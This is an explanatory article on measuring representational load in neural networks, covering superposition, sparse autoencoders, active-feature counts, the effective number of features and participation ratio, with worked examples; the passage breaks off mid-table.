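# Measuring representational load inside a neural network and finding where explanations of it stop working

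## What it means for a representation to be crowded

Representational load is how crowded a neural network's internal representation is, meaning how much a layer represents relative to its capacity. No single number fully measures it. Load matters to researchers who try to explain how a network produces its behaviour, because an explanation that works at low load may fail at high load.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or point, in d-dimensional space. In a language model, each layer has one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text. Researchers look in these vectors for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues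 (2026), gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples.

The usual model treats a feature as a direction in activation space with a strength. If feature i has the direction wᵢ and the strength xᵢ, the activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ,

where m is the number of features and a strength of zero means that the feature is absent. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of h with a readout vector, in the simplest case wᵢ itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the evidence for this linear picture and the counterexamples to it, and they treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

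When the feature directions are all at right angles, reading one feature picks up nothing from the others. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful case has three features and two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with colours, placing red along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2). These unit vectors are 120 degrees apart, as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. Suppose we read each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction and then applying ReLU, an operation also common inside networks, which sets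 negative results to zero.

| True strengths (red, green, blue) | Inner products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The feature directions are the same in every row, and only the strengths change. With one feature active, the overlap causes no errors because both false readings are negative and ReLU removes them. With two active at full strength, each of their readings drops to half, but the correct two still stand out. A faint green next to a full red disappears. When all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

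The faint green is still present in the activation, and a better reader could find it. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, so if no more than two features are ever active, the activation's position determines both strengths exactly. If all three can be active, no reader can recover the strengths, because adding the same amount to each does not change the activation. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon colour with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) give the same activation.

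The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions, with only slight overlap between any two. When only a few features are active, these overlaps add little error to the reading of any one feature. Crowding becomes a problem as more features become active and the errors accumulate.

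### The 2022 toy model

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed it clearly in small trained networks. Each input was a list x of feature strengths. A strength was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network mapped x to a smaller number of dimensions through a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions. It then computed a reconstruction, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset for each feature. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance the researchers had set. A version without the ReLU served as the baseline.

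With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the baseline always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense. As sparsity rose, it fit in more features, starting with the less important ones, which it arranged in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions). At high sparsity, every feature shared its space with others. A smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, went through the same sequence. On dense data, it gave two features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

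The case of two features and one dimension shows why sparsity has this effect. The network can use the dimension for one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both in opposite directions. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S, ignoring one gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4, even with the best constant guess for its value. Sharing causes error only when both are active, which happens with probability p², and its average squared error with zero offset is p²/3. Sharing therefore gives the smaller error when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, ignoring a feature gives about nine times as much error as sharing.

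Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of the candidate solutions in this way while varying both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. They also trained ten networks at each setting. Both the calculated and the trained solutions switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it the whole dimension. They call this a phase change, in which the best solution jumps where two loss curves cross.

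Training optimizes a code's average performance, so inputs count in proportion to how often they occur. If 20 features are each active 5% of the time, only about one input in 390 has five or more active together. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by the number of active features and note that, as sparsity approaches 1, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate. Training on such sparse features therefore puts almost no pressure on a code to represent crowded inputs accurately.

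It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large networks, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. The researchers chose the features in the toy model, but in a trained language model nobody knows in advance what the features are, how many there are or which directions represent them.

### Estimating features in trained networks

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with setting off efforts to recover features by dictionary learning, an older technique for rewriting signals as sums of a few standard parts. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z of strengths, one for each direction in a learned dictionary. Its decoder adds up the dictionary directions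 in those strengths to give a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. If the activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, the learned dictionary should resemble that set.

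Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Its best-known symptom is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, but such neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. Dictionary methods can also return interpretable directions where there is no superposition. More troubling, Shi and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Good scores alone are therefore not enough to show that an SAE's estimate of the features is right.

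Research on how loss falls with model size also suggests that crowding is worth taking seriously in language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that earlier theories of this scaling implicitly assumed weak superposition, which may not fit language models. The paper's toy networks reached lower losses under strong superposition. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the losses of toy networks, not from a count of the features in a real model.

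### Three things that "load" can mean

The word "load" could refer to at least three quantities, and they can move independently.

Feature load, m/d, is the number of features a layer represents divided by its number of dimensions. In the colour example it is 3/2. It is a property of the trained layer and doesn't change with the input.

The active-feature count, k, is the number of features present at the same time on one input. It varies from input to input and, in a language model, from token to token.

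Interference is the error that other active features add when one feature is read on a given input. It depends on how many other features are active, which ones they are, and how strongly they are active.

Another of the toy networks shows that two inputs can have the same m/d and the same k but different amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features in 10 dimensions, where the features came in two sets of ten and the members of a set always appeared together. The network gave each set ten directions that were nearly at right angles to one another, so most of the overlap was between the sets. An input that activates one whole set has k = 10 and almost no interference. An input that mixed five features from each set would also have k = 10, but its features would interfere with one another.

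The literature does not always keep to this distinction. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses "interference" for how far two feature directions are from a right angle. Shi and colleagues use it for what a readout picks up from overlapping features that are nonzero on the same input. It is clearer to call the fixed geometric property "overlap" and the error on an actual input "interference", because a code with considerable overlap may have very little interference on its usual inputs. "Capacity" is used even more loosely. Shi and colleagues count seven quantities under that name, each measuring a different resource.

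### Why an explanation may fail on crowded inputs

In interpretability, a mechanism is a proposed account of the internal steps by which a network produces a behaviour. In an invented example, researchers explain how a language model closes quotations correctly by proposing that an early component writes a feature meaning "inside a quotation", and a later component reads that feature and makes the closing mark more likely. They develop this account on short prompts that contain little besides a quotation. Few other features are active, so the later component's reading stays close to the feature's true strength, and the account predicts the output well.

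A long prompt with several speakers, a passage of code and a change of language plausibly raises k, though length alone does not guarantee this. Each extra active feature whose direction overlaps with the readout vector shifts the number that the later component receives, and at some point that number no longer tracks whether a quotation is open.

The network may then get the closing mark wrong, or it may still get it right because another component, inactive on the short prompts, corrects the reading. The two-step account explains neither outcome, so it lacks mechanism fidelity here. Mechanism fidelity is how well a proposed mechanism predicts what the network does, and it is separate from how well the network does its task. An account that included the overlaps might correctly predict the network's mistake, and it would then be faithful on an input where the network fails.

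Common practice makes such failures easy to miss. Barez and colleagues explain that in one major line of work on circuits (subgraphs of a network's computation proposed as mechanisms), researchers define a capability by a dataset of queries and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Suppose a circuit has a fidelity of 0.98 on the 95% of queries that are simple and 0.40 on the 5% that are crowded. Its average is 0.95, the same as that of a circuit that scores 0.95 on every query, although anyone who wanted to rely on an explanation for difficult inputs would strongly prefer the second circuit. A load curve, which plots fidelity against a measure of load, distinguishes the two, but only if the dataset contains crowded inputs. A dataset built from one narrow kind of text might activate only features that the network keeps at right angles to one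 another, in which case the curve would not reveal the crowding.

### The precedent of associative memories

Plotting performance against load is older than interpretability. A Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, stores patterns in the connections between N neurons. Given a damaged version of a pattern, it updates its neurons until they settle, ideally on the original. In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) let the number of stored patterns p grow in proportion to N, p = αN, and found that the memory works only while α is below a critical value of about 0.14.

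That ratio of patterns to neurons is the load, and recall collapses when it exceeds the critical value. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes a network that can reliably retrieve 137 patterns of 1,000 bits each, but with one or two more, its output bears no meaningful relation to anything stored. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* traces retrieval errors to a cause resembling the one in the colour example: random overlaps between stored patterns, which matter more as the load rises.

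Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks*, in effect measured a load curve. They trained networks of 100 neurons on more and more patterns, started each network in a stored pattern, let it settle, and scored recall by the cosine similarity between the final state and the pattern. They defined capacity as the largest load below which this score stays above 0.95. With a new learning rule and the same retrieval procedure, capacity was 1.59 patterns per neuron (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.61), more than ten times the classical figure. Whether a memory fails at a given number of patterns per neuron therefore depends on how the network stores the patterns.

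A Hopfield network is only partly comparable to a layer of a language model. Its load, like m/d, measures how much is stored, but it recalls one pattern at a time, so it has no equivalent of k. A layer also may not collapse as sharply. A Hopfield network feeds its errors back into the next update, which can turn a small error into a large one. A single reading from a layer has no such feedback, so a gradual decline is at least as plausible there.

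### An example with 400 features in 100 dimensions

Numbers are easier to compare on a fixed case. Take a layer with d = 100 dimensions and m = 400 features, so that the feature load is 4. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions spread evenly through the space. "Evenly" has an exact meaning here: the directions form a tight frame, which is to say that the matrix W with the directions as its columns satisfies

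WWᵀ = A·I,

where I is the identity matrix and A is a constant. No part of the space then gets more than its share of the features. For unit vectors A equals m/d, which is 4 in this case and 3/2 for the three colours.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse random inputs in which each feature switches on independently and has strength 1 when active. If each of 400 features is active with probability 1%, an input has k = 4 active features on average, and most inputs fall within about two of that. At 10%, the average is k = 40, and most inputs fall within about six of it. The first setting fits the ordering that Ivanitskiy and colleagues take as typical of superposition, with far fewer active features than dimensions and fewer dimensions than features. The second fits less well, since 40 is not small next to 100 dimensions.

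Unlike the features in this simplified setup, real features vary in strength, some occur far more often than others, and many occur together, which was enough to change the geometry of the code in the toy models. The simplification helps with measurement because the directions are the same at k = 4 and at k = 40, so any difference in how well a reader does comes from the inputs alone.

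## Counting features: active on one input, in use across a dataset

In the example with 400 features, the active-feature count k is known because whoever sets up the example chooses which features are active. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate k, and different tools can give very different estimates for the same activation vector. This count is separate from the number of features the network uses across a whole dataset. A network might use thousands of features across a large body of text but have only a few dozen active at any one token.

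### Where the active-feature count comes from

Counts are cleanest on synthetic data. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, a feature load of about 21, with an average of 34 features active per input. Because the generator controls which features are present, the true k of every input is known and can be compared with an SAE's estimate.

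With a real network, a researcher can list properties, label text for each one and count how many labels apply. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A researcher who checked those four would report k = 4. That count could be too low, because the network may also represent properties nobody listed, or too high, because it may not represent all the listed properties that apply. Testing whether a probe can read each label from the activation helps with the second problem but not the first.

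Most published counts come from SAEs. Researchers often call each entry of an SAE's list of strengths, z, a latent, which keeps the word "feature" for what the network itself represents. The L0 of an input is the number of its nonzero latents:

L0(h) = number of i for which zᵢ > 0.

In papers, an undefined "L0" usually means the average of this number over many tokens. L0 equals k only if every active feature has exactly one active latent and no latent is active without its feature.

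### Thresholds and penalties

Suppose an SAE activates only five latents on a token, with strengths 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. The L0 for that token is 5. Treating strengths below 0.1 as noise lowers the count to 3, and a cutoff of 0.5 lowers it to 2. The activation alone does not determine which cutoff is right.

Interference can distort the count too. In the three-colour example, counting the nonzero readings after ReLU would give 1 for a full red with a faint green and 0 for all three colours at full strength, so the input with the most colours would get the lowest count. An SAE is more flexible than this method, but it can't recover a distinction that the activation no longer contains.

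The sparsity penalty used in training acts as a cutoff as well. Take one dictionary direction of length 1, at right angles to the others, and let a be the inner product of h with it. This latent's part of the standard loss is

(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0,

which is smallest at z = max(0, a − λ/2). A latent whose a is below λ/2 therefore switches off, and every other latent loses λ/2 of its strength. If the five strengths above are the values of a, then λ = 0.2 turns them into 1.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and L0 falls from 5 to 3 although nothing in the network has changed. A trained encoder only approximates this minimum, but the direction of the effect is the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) draws the consequence that the strengths such an SAE reports are systematically too low.

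TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the K highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero (the researcher chooses K, which is distinct from the true count k). The same paper treats K as identical to L0, but its printed code applies a ReLU after the selection, so K is only an upper limit on L0. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when K is large, the lowest selected score is often negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) reports this effect on a handful of test texts. Its TopK SAEs activated exactly K latents at settings from 20 to 320 but often fewer at 640.

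Two other designs let the count vary from input to input. BatchTopK SAEs keep the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that the researcher therefore fixes the average count over the batch but not the count for each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, and a penalty in the loss controls how many latents pass their thresholds.

### The same count with different members

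A fixed count can hide changes in which latents are active. Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with K set to 32, 64 or 128 and three dictionary sizes, then measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on paraphrases of it. Rare latents, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active in 64.5% of cases at K = 32, 59.1% at K = 64 and 49.7% at K = 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%.

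They trace the losses to the cutoff. At a larger K, the last latent selected and the first rejected tend to have nearly equal scores, so a slight rewording can swap them. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it on 0.6%. Some of these losses may be correct, since a rare latent may stand for a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. Still, two phrasings of one sentence can have the same L0 but different amounts of interference.

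### Splitting and absorption

Even a clearly active latent may not represent one whole feature. In feature splitting, several latents share a single feature. For example, a larger dictionary might replace one latent for "mentions a dog" with separate latents for different breeds. If each mention of a dog activates only one of these, L0 stays the same, but more latents are in use across the dataset. If several are active together, L0 also counts the feature more than once. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a model's personas, cites earlier measurements that average roughly 1.5 to 3 latents per feature.

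Feature absorption lowers L0, the count of active latents. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "country" and another for "Canada". Both should activate on every mention of Canada, but training can reduce the number of active latents by adding the country direction to the Canada latent. The country latent then doesn't activate on "Canada", although the network still represents Canada as a country, so L0 is one lower than the number of features present.

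The setting of K affects both splitting and absorption. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. TopK SAEs split each test feature into 3.0 latents on average at K = 20 and 1.2 at K = 80. Their absorption rate fell from 0.26 to 0.16 over the same range, with a slight rise in between. At K = 20, a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, split each feature into only 1.1 latents on average and had an absorption rate of 0.11. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, with almost the same average L0, can therefore differ in what one active latent represents.

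### What a wrongly set L0 does

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with the wrong one learns the wrong features. Researchers have often chosen L0 by preference, trading a shorter description of the activation against a more accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average and some pairs occurring together more or less often than chance. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered the features exactly. With L0 at 18, many latents were still right but others had become mixtures. With L0 at 5, every latent combined its own feature with positive amounts of features that tend to accompany it and negative amounts of features that tend not to. Superposition cannot be the cause, because the features were all at right angles to one another.

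A smaller case from their proof shows why training favours the mixtures. Two features are at right angles. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest, always with strength 1. The SAE may use only one latent per input. If that latent points along the first feature, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the second feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. If it points halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the second group perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on each input in the first, for an average of 0.2, half as much.

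With the 50 features, the trained SAE also had a lower reconstruction error at an L0 of 5 (2.73) than an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features (4.88). Anyone choosing between the two by this error would discard the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test for language models, where the true count is unknown. Mixed latents share components, so their directions should overlap more than those of clean latents. In the toy data, the average overlap between pairs of dictionary directions was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that predict labelled properties from a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low. In one Gemma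 layer the overlap stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the test mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings rather than for finding the best one.

The figure of 200 is the L0 at which one kind of SAE of one width seems to work best, not the number of features that these models have active on a typical token. The best L0 depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, its best L0 was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, even though the data still had 11 features active. A single best value may not exist, since at an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

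These findings are in some tension with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that raising K makes rare latents less dependable. The two studies used different models and measured different things. One measured whether a latent points in the right direction, and the other measured whether it stays active under paraphrase. Both could be right, in which case an SAE might need a high L0 to learn clean directions, but the set of active latents would then be unstable near the cutoff. Reconstruction error was a poor guide in both studies. In the GPT-2 experiments, it fell over the same range of K in which stability got worse.

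### SAEs whose count varies by input

A load curve needs inputs with different feature counts. A TopK SAE gives nearly every input the same L0 by design, so almost all prompts would land on a single point on the horizontal axis.

The number of active latents in a BatchTopK SAE varies between inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which introduced the method, reports a model with one active latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, where the activation contains little information. Stępień and colleagues call this variation "largely incidental", because several high scores may reflect redundancy or noise rather than several distinct features. In their design, a small auxiliary network trained jointly with the SAE predicts a count for each input, and a penalty keeps the average count near a chosen target.

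The predicted counts for images look sensible. They were low for pictures of a single object on a plain background and high for pictures with several objects or written text. When the researchers removed content from complex pictures, the count fell, but covering an area with a black rectangle lowered it less than blurring the area or filling it in with background. They suggest that the predictor partly treats sharp artificial edges as information. So the count seems to track how much there is to reconstruct, which is related to the number of meaningful features but not the same. The budget also sets the general level of the counts, so comparisons between inputs are more informative than individual counts.

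Yao and colleagues link the count to text difficulty more directly. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, score passages for complexity from 0 to 10, trained a linear probe to predict the score from a model's activations, and used a fixed formula to convert the prediction into a value of K. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, this gave 103 active latents for the simplest text and 394 for the most complex. The formula makes the count rise with the score whatever the network does, so these figures are not evidence that difficult text activates more features in the network. They also report better reconstruction than SAEs with a fixed K, which is some indirect support for the idea.

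### Why the mean of k is not enough

An explanation can fail at very different rates on two datasets with the same average k. For the layer with 400 features, one dataset might draw 95% of its inputs from the setting with about 4 active features and 5% from the setting with about 40, for an average of 5.8. In a second dataset, each feature might be active independently with a probability of 1.45% on every input, which also gives an average of 5.8. A mechanism that predicts the network well when k is below 20 and fails above that would fail on about 5% of the first dataset and on fewer than one input in 100,000 of the second.

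A mean L0 would not distinguish these datasets. The upper percentiles of k and the number of inputs at each level of k are more useful. In a language model, the average over a long passage can also stay low even if very many features are active on the one token the mechanism depends on. Because the count depends on the SAE, it is worth checking whether a second SAE with a different width or L0 ranks the inputs in roughly the same order.

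### From one input to a dataset

The simplest count for a whole dataset is the number of latents that are active at least once. This number can be far below the size of the dictionary or close to it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) mentions released JumpReLU SAEs in which fewer than 26% of latents are ever active. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), by contrast, fewer than 0.025% of latents had been inactive throughout the previous ten million token occurrences. That paper reports this figure separately from L0, since a dictionary can be in full use across the data while each input activates only a small part of it.

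The weakness of this count is that a latent active once in a million tokens adds as much to it as a latent active in every sentence. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that weights latents by how much the network uses them. They add up each latent's strength over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents:

pᵢ = (sum of zᵢ over the dataset) / (sum of all latents' strengths over the dataset).

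The shares pᵢ add up to 1, so one can take their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, and then its exponential:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = exp(H(p)).

F, the effective number of features, is the number of equally used features that would have the same entropy as the actual activation shares. It equals 1 when a single latent has all the activation, and the number of latents when all have equal shares. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition as F/d, where d is the width of the layer.

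Take four latents whose strengths over a small dataset add up to 8, 4, 2 and 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and

H = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 ≈ 1.21,

so F ≈ 3.36. In a layer with two dimensions, F/d would be 1.68. The plain count is 4 in every row below, while F depends on how evenly the latents share the activation.

| Total strength of each latent | Shares | F |
|---|---|---|
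| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 each | 4.00 |
| 8, 4, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 |

Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. The family includes the plain count and a measure with the same form as the participation ratio.

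F is computed from latents, so faults in the latents affect it too. If the first latent in the example splits into two equal halves, the totals become 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and F rises from 3.36 to 4.76 even though the network hasn't changed. If every feature splits evenly into two latents, F doubles.

F also depends on the sparsity penalty λ. For directions of length 1, the loss that Bereska and colleagues minimise makes each latent's best strength its contribution to the reconstruction minus λ/2, as derived earlier, so weak latents lose a larger fraction of their strength than strong ones. For two equally frequent latents with contributions of 2.0 and 0.3, F is 1.47 without a penalty and 1.37 with λ = 0.2. Their appendix instead states that the best strength is the contribution divided by λ, which does not follow from their loss. Under that formula, for given contributions, changing λ would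 scale all strengths alike and leave the shares unchanged. Their general idea of the penalty as a budget for which latents compete still holds, since larger contributions go with larger shares, but the shares partly reflect how the researcher set the penalty.

### Tests of the entropy count

Bereska and colleagues first tested F on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They trained 100 networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, over almost the whole range of sparsity and with each feature less important than the one before. They computed a reference value for each network's superposition from its weights. Then, without using the weights, they trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors and computed F from its output. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. When they applied an older measure based on the size of the weights to the SAE, it gave values between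 0.1 and 0.7, but the expected values were 1 to 4.

A correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that F rises and falls with the superposition in these networks. It is weaker evidence that the values of F are correct, because a measure that was always double the true value would have the same correlation. The result held across most SAE settings but got worse when the penalty was extreme or the dictionary was much too small or very large.

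A second test asked whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. The paper compares this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The test networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each requiring them to decide whether the sum of four bits was odd or even, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. Dictionaries ranged from half the width of the layer to 16 times it. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it was still growing at the largest dictionary, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. With a penalty of 10, features disappeared. Before trusting F on a new network, researchers therefore need to check that it levels off at a penalty strong enough to prevent splitting but weak enough to preserve the features.

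The researchers also applied F to a real language model, Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for its 512-dimensional layers. In an early layer, which the paper labels MLP 1, about 21,000 latents were active on the text sample, but they amounted to only 5,600 effective features because many were active only rarely or weakly.

However, the paper also gives a different count for the same layer. A figure caption puts the peak at MLP 1 at 10,000 features, or 20 times the number of neurons, and the main text repeats the factor of 20. With 512 neurons, that factor matches the caption's 10,000, while 5,600 features would give a factor of about 11. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Until someone repeats the calculation, it is safer to say that F/d for this layer was between 11 and 20 by this method. Even that range depends on the SAE, because the convergence check on Pythia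 varied the number of text samples but not the size of the dictionary.

### Whether F is a number of neurons

Bereska and colleagues make a stronger claim, based on Shannon's source coding theorem, that F is the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. If F has this meaning, interference is unavoidable when F/d exceeds 1. Otherwise, F/d is an index with no such threshold.

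The theorem is about a source that emits one symbol at a time, symbol i having probability pᵢ. No lossless code can use fewer than H(p) units of information per symbol on average, and some codes come arbitrarily close to this limit. The quantity exp(H(p)) is then the number of equally likely symbols that would need codes of the same average length. This supports the name "effective alphabet size", which the paper uses in its appendix and its discussion of limits. The theorem does not involve neurons. A layer can have several features active together, which a source with one symbol at a time cannot represent, and a neuron's activation can vary continuously. Alphabet sizes also multiply when independent sources are combined, whereas neuron counts add, so two sources with 10 symbols each have 100 joint symbols, but two groups of 10 neurons have 20 neurons.

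The claim can fail even in a small case. Suppose four features have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. F is then 1.18, so by the claim two neurons should be more than enough. But if the features can occur together in any combination and at any strength, recovering all the strengths exactly takes four dimensions. The three rare features make up little of the total activation, but whenever they are present, each needs a dimension just as the common one does.

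The claim can also fail in the other direction. If the three colours appear one at a time and equally often, F is 3 while the layer has two dimensions. According to the claim, there must be interference, but the readings after ReLU are exact.

Part of the claim does hold, because F/d above 1 implies overlap as long as each latent corresponds to a separate feature of the network. The reason is simpler than the coding theorem. F can never exceed the number of latents in use, so if F is greater than d, more than d latents are in use, and more than d directions cannot all be at right angles. But features that overlap may not interfere on the inputs that occur, and features may interfere even when F/d is below 1.

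### How far to rely on F

Bereska and colleagues claim less for F in their discussion of limits than in their definition, recommending it for comparisons rather than as a literal count of features. They think the absolute number may still mean something in tightly constrained cases such as their compressed transformers. Feature splitting and latents that serve no purpose in the network raise F, while poor reconstruction or feature merging can lower it. The calculation also assumes that features are independent and that a latent's strength indicates its importance, but real networks violate both assumptions. F also depends on the text that produces the activations, so a dataset from a narrow domain gives a count for that domain only.

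Their remedy is to compare networks under identical SAE settings, because they expect a change of settings to shift all measurements in the same way. The results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a reason to doubt this. If two networks have different numbers of features active per input, the same dictionary size and penalty may suit one network and be badly wrong for the other, and part of the difference in F would come from the SAEs. A comparison is more convincing if its result holds at several settings, each in the range where F has levelled off for both networks.

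Even with these corrections, F would not measure simultaneous load, because summing over the dataset removes all information about which latents were active together. The totals of 8, 4, 2 and 2 could come from 16 inputs that each activate one latent at strength 1, or from four inputs that each activate all four latents, with strengths of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. F is 3.36 in both cases, but k is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

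The layer with 400 features in 100 dimensions gives the same result on a larger scale. Every feature is equally likely to be active and has the same strength, so over a large sample each has a share of 1/400. F is therefore 400 and F/d is 4, whether 4 features are active on an average input or 40. With 10,000 inputs, chance differences between the features would lower F only slightly, to about 398 in the sparse setting, and F would stay even closer to 400 in the dense one. F measures how many features are in use across the dataset, which here is all m of them.

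The same formula can also be useful on a single input, although Bereska and colleagues do not test it that way. For the five strengths 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, it gives an effective count of 2.6. Dropping the two smallest strengths lowers this to 2.4, whereas L0 falls from 5 to 3, so the effective count depends less on the cutoff. It still depends on the SAE, which determines the strengths. In the 400-feature layer, where every active feature has strength 1, the effective count equals k on each input, so it distinguishes the two settings, which the dataset-wide F cannot do.

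## Effective dimensionality and what it misses

The effective number of features, F, depends on an SAE, so a different SAE can give a different F for the same network. Measures of effective dimensionality avoid this problem because researchers compute them from the activations alone. They estimate how many of a layer's dimensions the activations occupy, but they can fail entirely to reflect how crowded the layer is once it has more features than dimensions.

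### Two counts from one spectrum

The starting point is a layer's activations over a dataset, with their mean subtracted. Their covariance matrix is a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th of them. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. The participation ratio is

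PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR equals D. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that, for language models, PR equals the width of the layer when variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variance lies along one line. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out PR's advantage over the rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. One tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR.

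In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed a count based on entropy instead. Their effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), uses the formula for F, but with pᵢ as the share of the total variance along direction i.

For the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, the participation ratio is 8²/(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22 ≈ 2.91. Each eigenvalue's share of the total matches that of the four latents used earlier to illustrate F, so the effective rank is 3.36, the same value as F in that example. The participation ratio and effective rank differ much more when one large eigenvalue comes with many small ones.

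| Spectrum | Rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
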